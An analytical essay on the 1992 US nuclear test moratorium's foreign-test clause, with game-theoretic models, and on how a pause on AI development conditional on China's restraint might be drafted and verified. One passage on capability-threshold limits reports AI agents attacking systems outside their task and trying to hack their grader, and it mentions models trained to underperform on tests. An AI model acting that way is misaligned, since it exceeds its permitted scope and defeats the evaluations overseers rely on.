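*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs from the behaviour of states rather than from surveys about imaginary crises, using a model in which countries face each other repeatedly. In the model, a country is more willing to accept a large audience cost for backing down if it expects a lasting peace afterwards. Clear examples of audience costs in crises since 1945 are rare. Leaders usually avoid threats that leave them no way out, and voters tend to care more about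 the policy than about the President's consistency.

This suggests that audience costs supported the American promise but not the American threat. In a poll that Mitchell cited in 1992, 72 percent of Americans wanted testing to stop, either unconditionally or temporarily while the government sought a wider ban. Only 7 percent wanted to continue testing regardless of what other nations did. A President who tested first would have offended most Americans, but one who ignored a foreign test would have given most of them what they wanted. Clinton ignored foreign tests in 1993 and 1998 and seems to have suffered no political damage. The experiments apply only loosely to this case, since respondents may feel differently about a test in the desert than about a war.

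### When conditional restraint holds

Schelling and Fearon mainly explain how a state can make others believe it. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, asked how two hostile states could begin to restrain themselves when neither trusted the other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed that one state announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other to do something similar. The first state would keep enough weapons to defend itself and, if the other took advantage, would respond in a limited way and then try again.

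President Kennedy made a similar pledge on 10 June 1963, when he said the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty did not result from the pledge alone. The three governments had been negotiating for years, and Kennedy announced new talks in the same speech.

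Section 507 resembles Osgood's plan until another country conducts a nuclear test. Osgood wanted a limited response followed by another attempt at restraint, but subsection (f) doesn't limit the American response or provide a way to restore the ban.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the same problem by having computer programs play a simple game against each other many times. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he showed that selfish players can cooperate without an authority to enforce agreements, provided they care enough about future rounds. In a nuclear testing version of the game, two states each decide every year whether to test. The numbers below show how much the first state values each outcome.

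| | Second state refrains | Second state tests |
|---|---|---|
| First state refrains | 3 | 0 |
| First state tests | 5 | 1 |

If the game lasts only one year, each state does better by testing, whatever the other does. Both then get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had tested.

Now suppose the game has no known end, and each state refrains until the other tests, then tests every year afterwards. Let *w* be the weight a state gives to next year's result relative to this year's, from 0 if it ignores the future to nearly 1 if it cares about both years almost equally. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). A state that tests now gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

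Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. A state with a weight of 0.8 gets 15 from restraint and 9 from testing, so it refrains. At 0.3 it gets about 4.3 from restraint and 5.4 from testing, so it tests.

The rule in this example resembles subsection (f), under which one foreign test ends the ban permanently. Axelrod's most successful program, tit for tat, was more forgiving. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. A state that tests once against tit for tat gets 5, then 0 when the other state tests in return, and after that both refrain again. Two years of restraint would have given it 3 + 3*w*. Cheating once is therefore unattractive only if *w* is at least two-thirds.

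Congress could have written something like tit for tat by allowing one American test for each foreign one. This milder punishment would deter only more patient states, but the ban could survive a single violation. The harsher rule in subsection (f) should in theory deter more governments, but one foreign test ends the whole ban.

### Where the game differs from the world

In the game, each state sees immediately what the other has done. Suppose instead that a cheating state tests every year, with a probability *q* of being caught each time, and receives 5 a year until it is caught. Restraint then holds only if *w* is at least 1/(1 + *q*).

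| Chance of catching a test | Weight on the future needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

The figures overstate the danger from very small tests, which are the hardest to detect but also the least useful. If a hidden test is worth 3.5 instead of 5, a 25 percent chance of catching it lowers the weight a state must place on the future back to 0.5. Muffled explosions of a few hundred tons are more difficult cases because they can be both hard to identify and useful to weapons designers. The Nevada tunnel experiment described in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) aimed to improve detection. Better detection would make restraint more attractive even to a state that placed no more weight on the future than before.

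The game also assumes that both states value the outcomes in the same way. A government that needs its first reliable weapon may care little about whether the Americans test. If it values a world in which everyone tests at 4 instead of 1, it gets 5 now and 4 in every later year by testing, compared with 3 a year by refraining, so it will test however much weight it gives the future. India in 1998 was probably closer to this case, since its reasons for testing had to do with China, Pakistan and its own politics.

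A further assumption is that a state will carry out its threat. In the table, a state whose rival tests gets 1 if it also tests and 0 if it does not, so testing is the better response. The United States apparently had the opposite preference. It did not test in response to any of the 13 Chinese and French tests between 1993 and 1996, or to the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests that followed. A government that expects no test in response can test every year and receive 5 each time, so the threat gives it no reason to stop.

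When more than two states are involved, an American test in response to one state's test also punishes the states that have kept their word. If Clinton had responded to China's 1993 test with an American one, Russia and France would have lost the American restraint on which they had based their own. A state can avoid this problem by choosing a punishment that hurts only the violator, such as sanctions. But the only response section 507 offered was nuclear testing, which affects every state politically.

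### One rival or every foreign state

The Senate's version of August 1992 named only Russia, while the enacted law covers any foreign state. This change greatly affects how long a ban is likely to last. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has a 2 percent chance of testing in any year, independently of the others. A ban that depends on one rival then has a 98 percent chance of surviving each year and about an 82 percent chance (0.98^10) of surviving ten years.

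Eight foreign states now have nuclear weapons: Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If a test by any of them lifts the ban, the ban lasts ten years only if all eight go that long without testing, a total of 80 state-years. The chance of that is about 20 percent.

| States whose tests lift the ban | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years | Average time until a test lifts it |
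|---|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | 55% | 50 years |
| Two | 67% | 30% | 25 years |
| Eight | 20% | Less than 1% | 7 years |

Mitchell told the Senate that William Crowe, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an American moratorium to last as long as Russia and France suspended their tests. On those terms, the moratorium would have ended in September 1995, when France resumed testing.

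Governments do not make these decisions independently. Pakistan tested 17 days after India, largely because India had. If Pakistan would only ever test in response to India, the two count as one source of risk, and the chance that a ban covering eight states lasts ten years rises from 20 to 24 percent. The 2 percent annual risk is also too low for India in the late 1990s and probably too high for Britain. But the general result does not depend on these numbers, because adding a state to the list can only shorten the life of the ban.

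The enacted clause lasted just over 19 months. A ban that depended only on Russia might still be in force, because Moscow has not announced a test since 1990. But the United States has accused Russia of conducting experiments with a small nuclear yield, so such a ban would now be in dispute.

The wide trigger also gave Russia less reason to refrain. Under the August version, Russia could have kept the American ban in force by not testing, as long as Congress did not change the law. Under the enacted version, any of the other seven states could also end the ban, so in the same example it would have had only a 24 percent chance of still being in force after ten years, even if Russia never tested. In the repeated game, this risk raises the weight that Russia must place on the future to refrain from 0.5 to about 0.58. The increase is modest, but it weakens the leverage over other governments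 that Cohen had wanted from a condition.

Johnston raised a related objection that same evening about a different part of the bill. Dale Bumpers of Arkansas wanted to stop spending on the superconducting super collider unless other countries promised $650 million toward it. Johnston answered that the Senate "should not give foreigners a veto on this project." Subsection (f) gave every foreign government the power to end the American test ban, including those with no interest in American weapons and no quarrel with the United States.

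India's nuclear tests ended the American testing ban, apparently without India meaning them to, even though they did not make American warheads less reliable or help India attack the United States. The ban was also meant to reassure Russia and China, neither of which had tested since the cutoff.

A narrow trigger has the opposite weakness. If China had begun a large test programme, a law that named only Russia would have left the President waiting for Congress to amend it. Congress could have reduced both risks by listing Russia and China, or by adopting Cohen's requirement that a foreign test harm American security. A short list would have been better for a law meant to influence particular rivals, because each country on it could see how its own restraint would affect American testing.

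### Did the clause deter other countries?

The best evidence for deterrence is the timing. All five established nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time the clause took effect on 1 October 1996, and none has announced a test since. No country announced a test in the next 19 months. Any government considering a test during that time knew, or could have known, that one would free the United States to resume testing.

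But these governments had other reasons to stop. All five had signed the test-ban treaty in September 1996, and China and France had finished the tests they wanted before the clause applied. There is no sign that any of them took subsection (f) into account. The clause's one difficult case came in May 1998, when it failed to deter India from testing. India also faced American sanctions, which did it direct harm, and the possibility of a test in Nevada could hardly have worried it more than those. After that, the clause could not deter anyone because the American ban had already been lifted.

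A broader form of the argument is more convincing. Governments seem to expect that a test by one major power would lead to tests by the others, and this expectation probably restrains them. In September 2026, according to the Russian state outlet RT, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called President Trump's instruction to prepare for tests a direct threat to the moratorium. Putin had already said that Russia would respond in kind if others tested. But the expectation does not depend on the clause, since Russia and France had made their restraint conditional before Congress passed section 507, and the expectation has outlasted the American ban by 28 years.

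### Did it reassure sceptics in Congress?

According to the Congressional Record, Hatfield said he was adding the condition to "develop the broadest possible base of support", and he named Cohen's objection as the reason. A few hours later, 68 senators voted for the revised amendment. The earlier one-year halt had 53 sponsors, so at least 15 of the votes came from senators who had not sponsored it.

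The clause also helped Exon defend the law in 1996, because he could cite it in answer to Kyl's complaint that section 507 would bind the United States alone. Without it, he would have had to defend a ban that applied even while China was testing. The result was close enough that the lack of this answer might have changed it.

The number of votes the clause won in 1992 is hard to estimate because the sponsors also shortened the halt and allowed safety tests within the same few days, and Exon mainly cited those two changes to explain his support. Some senators voted yes only to keep negotiating. Cohen still wanted a different clause, although this one was supposed to satisfy him.

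Even so, the evidence is better here than for deterrence. A sponsor stated the purpose before the vote, and the condition addressed a specific complaint from opponents. Even if the condition did not convince Cohen, it probably made a permanent ban easier to accept for senators who disliked the United States giving up tests while other countries continued.

### Did it make any difference?

The clause probably changed very little, because American policy stayed the same under three different legal rules. The United States did not test when section 507 allowed up to 15 tests, when it prohibited them, or after an Indian test had lifted the prohibition. In each period, officials thought the arsenal was reliable enough and feared that an American test would lead to others.

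This argument is strong for October 1996 to May 1998, because Clinton had decided against testing and would almost certainly have refrained without a ban. It is weaker for 1992, when the whole package, including the condition, replaced a programme of about six tests a year. If even a few senators would support a permanent ban only with the condition, the condition contributed to the halt that Clinton inherited.

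The clause also made a legal difference after 1998. Under Hatfield's first draft, which had no exception for foreign tests, President Trump would have needed a new law to carry out his October 2025 instruction with an underground test. Under the Russia-only version, he would have had to ask Congress for a new law or argue that Russia's alleged experiments had already lifted the ban. Under the law Congress passed, he needed neither. By December 2026 he had not carried out an underground test.

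## What would a law pausing AI on condition of rivals' restraint have to settle?

In 1992 Congress stopped American tests first and let them resume if another country tested. Under the best-known conditional proposals for AI, the United States would not pause until China did. To write either kind of law for AI, Congress would have to settle questions it could skip in 1992, starting with exactly what to forbid.

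Companies build AI models by training them in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous number of examples to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the company rewards it for solving problems, writing code and being helpful. Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time.

### What the proposals of 2026 say

In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress passed laws on safety reviews, jobs and environmental harm, and expressly ended it. It would not depend on what other countries did.

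Other countries' laws matter only in the bill's section on exports. The Commerce Secretary would have to block sales of AI chips to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to the American ones. A foreign government could regain access to American chips by regulating its own companies. This condition is reciprocal, but it applies to trade, and meeting it would not end the American halt.

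Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, followed in September with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, commits the United States to seek international agreements but lists no condition about rivals. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 6 December Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres, and for an end to sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

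As of early December 2026, no known bill would pause American AI and lift the pause if a rival ended its own. The conditional proposals come from company heads. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites two from early 2026. In January, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. In February, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

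Amodei's emphasis has since shifted. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On 6 December he backed a pause on condition that it was a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added "but we should try" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*). The statements are compatible if he thinks a pause is desirable only under conditions he does not expect to be met.

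A law that pauses AI development only after a rival pauses protects the leading country but gives the rival no reason to go first. Under a clause like the one in section 507, the United States would take the risk of pausing first, and China could lose the benefit of that pause if it continued. But Russia and France had already stopped testing when Congress acted in 1992, so the United States risked little by stopping too.

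### Private companies instead of a government programme

Congress stopped nuclear tests by denying money to a government programme. AI companies spend their own money and their investors', so Congress would have to forbid the work and punish anyone who continued. Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The data centre bill would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make later permits depend on compliance.

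The government has already kept finished models off the market. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its best models for about twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Axios reported that month, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that Amodei had argued the government should have the power to block dangerous models. A ban on training would go further by restricting work that companies do long before they have anything to sell.

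Private ownership also changes what happens when a ban ends. When India's test lifted the ban on American nuclear testing in May 1998, President Clinton could choose not to resume. If a Chinese violation lifted a ban on AI training, each American company would decide for itself, and any company that held back would expect its competitors to go ahead. This would make the threat to resume much more believable than it was under section 507, but a President who wanted to overlook a minor violation would have no easy way to do so.

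### Which act would the law forbid?

Apart from the very small experiments that governments argue about, a nuclear test is a distinct event, but AI development has no equivalent. A company may be pretraining one model, improving a second through reinforcement learning and selling a third, while all three help its researchers design the next. If a law forbade only one of these activities, companies would put more effort into the others.

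The simplest rule would forbid any training run that used more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A pause with that threshold would have left those training runs legal. The threshold would also fail as a trigger for lifting the pause, because a Chinese company could build a frontier model without crossing it.

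A lower threshold would catch more runs, but only for a time. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a company get the same result with fewer operations. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a limit on the total computing power a company uses might work better than a limit on each run.

Sanders's data centre bill comes close to this. It covers any site that companies use for AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. Buildings of that size are hard to hide. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, and an inspector who found a new one would still have to find out whether the company was using it to train models or to answer customers' questions.

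Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan liked the idea of shared measures, but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A company could obey a limit on loss alone and still make its models far better at writing code.

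The law could instead forbid training a model past a certain score on tests of what it can do. This comes closest to the actual concern, but the models may interfere with the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. A company could also train a model to do badly on the official tests.

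### Methods that improve during a halt

Opponents of the 1992 moratorium feared that weapons scientists would leave and lose their skills. AI researchers would probably lose much less skill during a pause, provided they kept their jobs and some of their computers. They could look for better algorithms in small experiments, with help from existing models. AI already does enough of this work that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of research and development.

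If research on algorithms continued during a two-year halt, the first large model afterward might be a much bigger advance than usual, leaving less time to notice new dangers. A law could also forbid that research, but inspectors would then have to police ideas and small experiments, most of which look like ordinary computer science.

A nuclear test takes years to prepare, while an AI company with its staff and chips in place could probably restart training within weeks. That speed would give China more reason to fear an American response than any nuclear power had in 1998, but also less warning if the United States broke the pause first.

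A halt also gives safety researchers time. In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how later ones might go wrong. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are strong enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. But the nuclear laboratories only had to maintain weapons that already worked. AI researchers would have to discover something nobody yet knows, and Congress could not predict how long that would take.

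### Who could look inside a laboratory?

Seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from another continent, but a training run produces no comparable signal, and even invited inspectors have trouble telling the public what they found. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, which evaluates AI risks, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

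This was a friendly inspection in a company's own country. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at a Chinese company, would ask for the same commercial secrets on behalf of the main competitor. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. That would help show China that American companies were keeping their word, but the United States would learn about Chinese companies only if China agreed to similar access.

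### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause does not come from any bill. It uses a test score as the limit, despite the weaknesses described above, because a limit on computing power would have missed much of the AI progress in 2026.

1. *Barred act.* No one under American jurisdiction may continue to train an AI model, at any stage, once it scores above the ceiling. The ceiling is the score of the best model on public sale when this Act takes effect.
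2. *Rival covered.* This ban depends on the conduct of China, including any company based in China or controlled from there, wherever it trains its models.
3. *Fact-finder.* A panel of five specialists with access to secret intelligence sets the tests. If a covered company releases a model above the ceiling, the panel shall confirm the score within 14 days. If the President alleges that an unreleased model is above the ceiling, the panel shall report within 30 days whether this is more likely than not. Congress then has 45 days to approve a finding against China, and the ceiling stays where it is unless Congress does so.
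4. *Permitted response.* After a confirmed release or an approved finding, the ceiling rises to the score of the Chinese model, or to the panel's estimate of it, and no higher.
5. *Permitted safety work.* Developers may study, test and repair existing models, and may train new ones below the ceiling.
6. *Return of restraint.* The ban continues at the new ceiling without further action by Congress.

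The fourth and sixth paragraphs add a limit on the American response and a way to keep the ban after a violation, both of which subsection (f) lacked.

Under the first paragraph, Chinese companies may train up to the same ceiling without triggering anything, so they could legally catch up with American companies. President Trump has said the United States is leading China "by a lot" and will stay ahead, so he would presumably object. Congress could instead set a lower ceiling for China, at the score of China's best model. But China would object to a pause that kept it in second place, much as it defended its 1993 nuclear test by pointing to the longer American record of testing.

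### Open defection by China

If a Chinese company released a model that clearly scored above the ceiling, the panel could test it directly, so there would be little to dispute. Within two weeks, American companies would be allowed to train up to the same score. Unlike the United States in 1998, they would almost certainly use that permission.

The clause works less well if a Chinese company has a stronger model that it has not released. American companies would be matching a product that might be several months old, and the President would have to make a separate allegation about the newer one. The ceiling could also rise many times. If China exceeded it slightly every few months, the pause would become a slow race, though American companies would never move ahead of the Chinese.

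If the company published the model itself for anyone to download, keeping American developers just below its level would do little for safety. But the clause would still keep them from building anything more powerful.

### A disputed report of secret training

Suppose American intelligence agencies notice that a large Chinese data centre is using far more electricity than before. They suspect a secret training run. China says the site is serving customers, and the panel is divided.

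A review of a few months would matter little before a nuclear test, but it could decide which country leads in AI. Under the illustrative clause, the panel and Congress may together take two and a half months, and American companies might need another month to restart. The table assumes that both countries start at the ceiling and that American companies make no progress until they restart.

| Time until agencies detect the training | American lag if China trains at full speed | American lag if secrecy halves its speed |
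|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.5 months | 2.8 months |
| 4 months | 7.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 8 months | 11.5 months | 5.8 months |

According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on a report by Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lag of 7.5 months would mean the Chinese model could handle tasks almost four times as long. The table probably overstates the damage, because American researchers would have kept improving their methods and could catch up faster than usual. The table also shows why Congress might want to shorten the review.

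A shorter review would increase the risk of acting on a false report. The proof required depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let *A* be the harm of keeping the ban when the report is true, *B* the harm of lifting it when the report is false, and *p* the probability that the report is true. Lifting the ban is better when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

The ban should end once the report is more than 25 percent likely to be true if a hidden Chinese lead would be three times as harmful as a needless return to racing, or more than 75 percent likely if the needless race would be three times as harmful. The clause's "more likely than not" standard is right only for someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. Amodei and Sanders would probably choose different thresholds, and better intelligence gathering would not settle that disagreement.

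### Defection by a minor actor

In the last case, a company in a small country with no ties to China trains a model above the ceiling. A clause that covered "a foreign state", like the one in section 507, might end the American ban at once. Under the illustrative clause, the ban stays in force and China keeps its reason to hold back.

The United States could respond by cutting off the company's chips, as Sanders's data centre bill would do for countries without comparable laws. That would punish only the violator, but it would do little if the company already had the chips it needed. Kaplan's figures suggest this is a realistic worry, since frontier models have needed less computing power than outsiders assumed.

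Naming one rival also makes the law easier to evade. A Chinese company might rent a data centre abroad or let a foreign partner run the training. The second paragraph of the clause therefore covers companies controlled from China, but investigators would have to trace the ownership, and the clause would not cover an independent partner. If a third country became a serious competitor, Congress would have to amend the law, and American companies would have to stay below the ceiling until it did.

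### Should a pause depend on China at all?

Amodei's main argument for a condition is that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A drafter would have to answer these questions, because a clause triggered by every Chinese advance makes sense only if every advance is dangerous.

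A reciprocity clause might also win votes, as Hatfield's did in 1992. Casar told reporters in September that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The clause would partly address that objection without waiting for an agreement, since the United States would be free to respond if China went ahead.

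In the same call, Sanders gave the best argument against any such condition. If the industry's leaders admit they are losing control of their products, he said, it is irresponsible to let them make those products more advanced. An American model that escapes human control is just as dangerous if a Chinese company is building one too. Lifting the American ban after a Chinese violation would therefore respond to one danger by creating another. Kyl had made a similar complaint about the nuclear clause in 1996.

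The two arguments are about different risks. A condition makes sense if the main risk is that China will use AI to dominate other countries, but if the main risk is that nobody can control the technology, the condition lifts the pause on American companies just when restraint is already failing elsewhere. Someone who takes both risks seriously could accept a clause that lets American companies match a violation but not exceed it.

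Others doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Someone who promises to pause on terms they think very unlikely to be met also gives up little. In Anthropic's defence, it has begun admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors or China.

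Opponents of any slowdown assume that the United States has to win. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A Senate resolution from April, reprinted by congress.wiki (2026), called for the United States to "dominate" AI compared with China. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the companies' calls, Parekh reports.

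The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures at home. On 29 September Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. It is not legally binding, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

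Talks with China have produced less. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Days later Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Without inspections, an American President would have to judge China's compliance mainly from intelligence reports.
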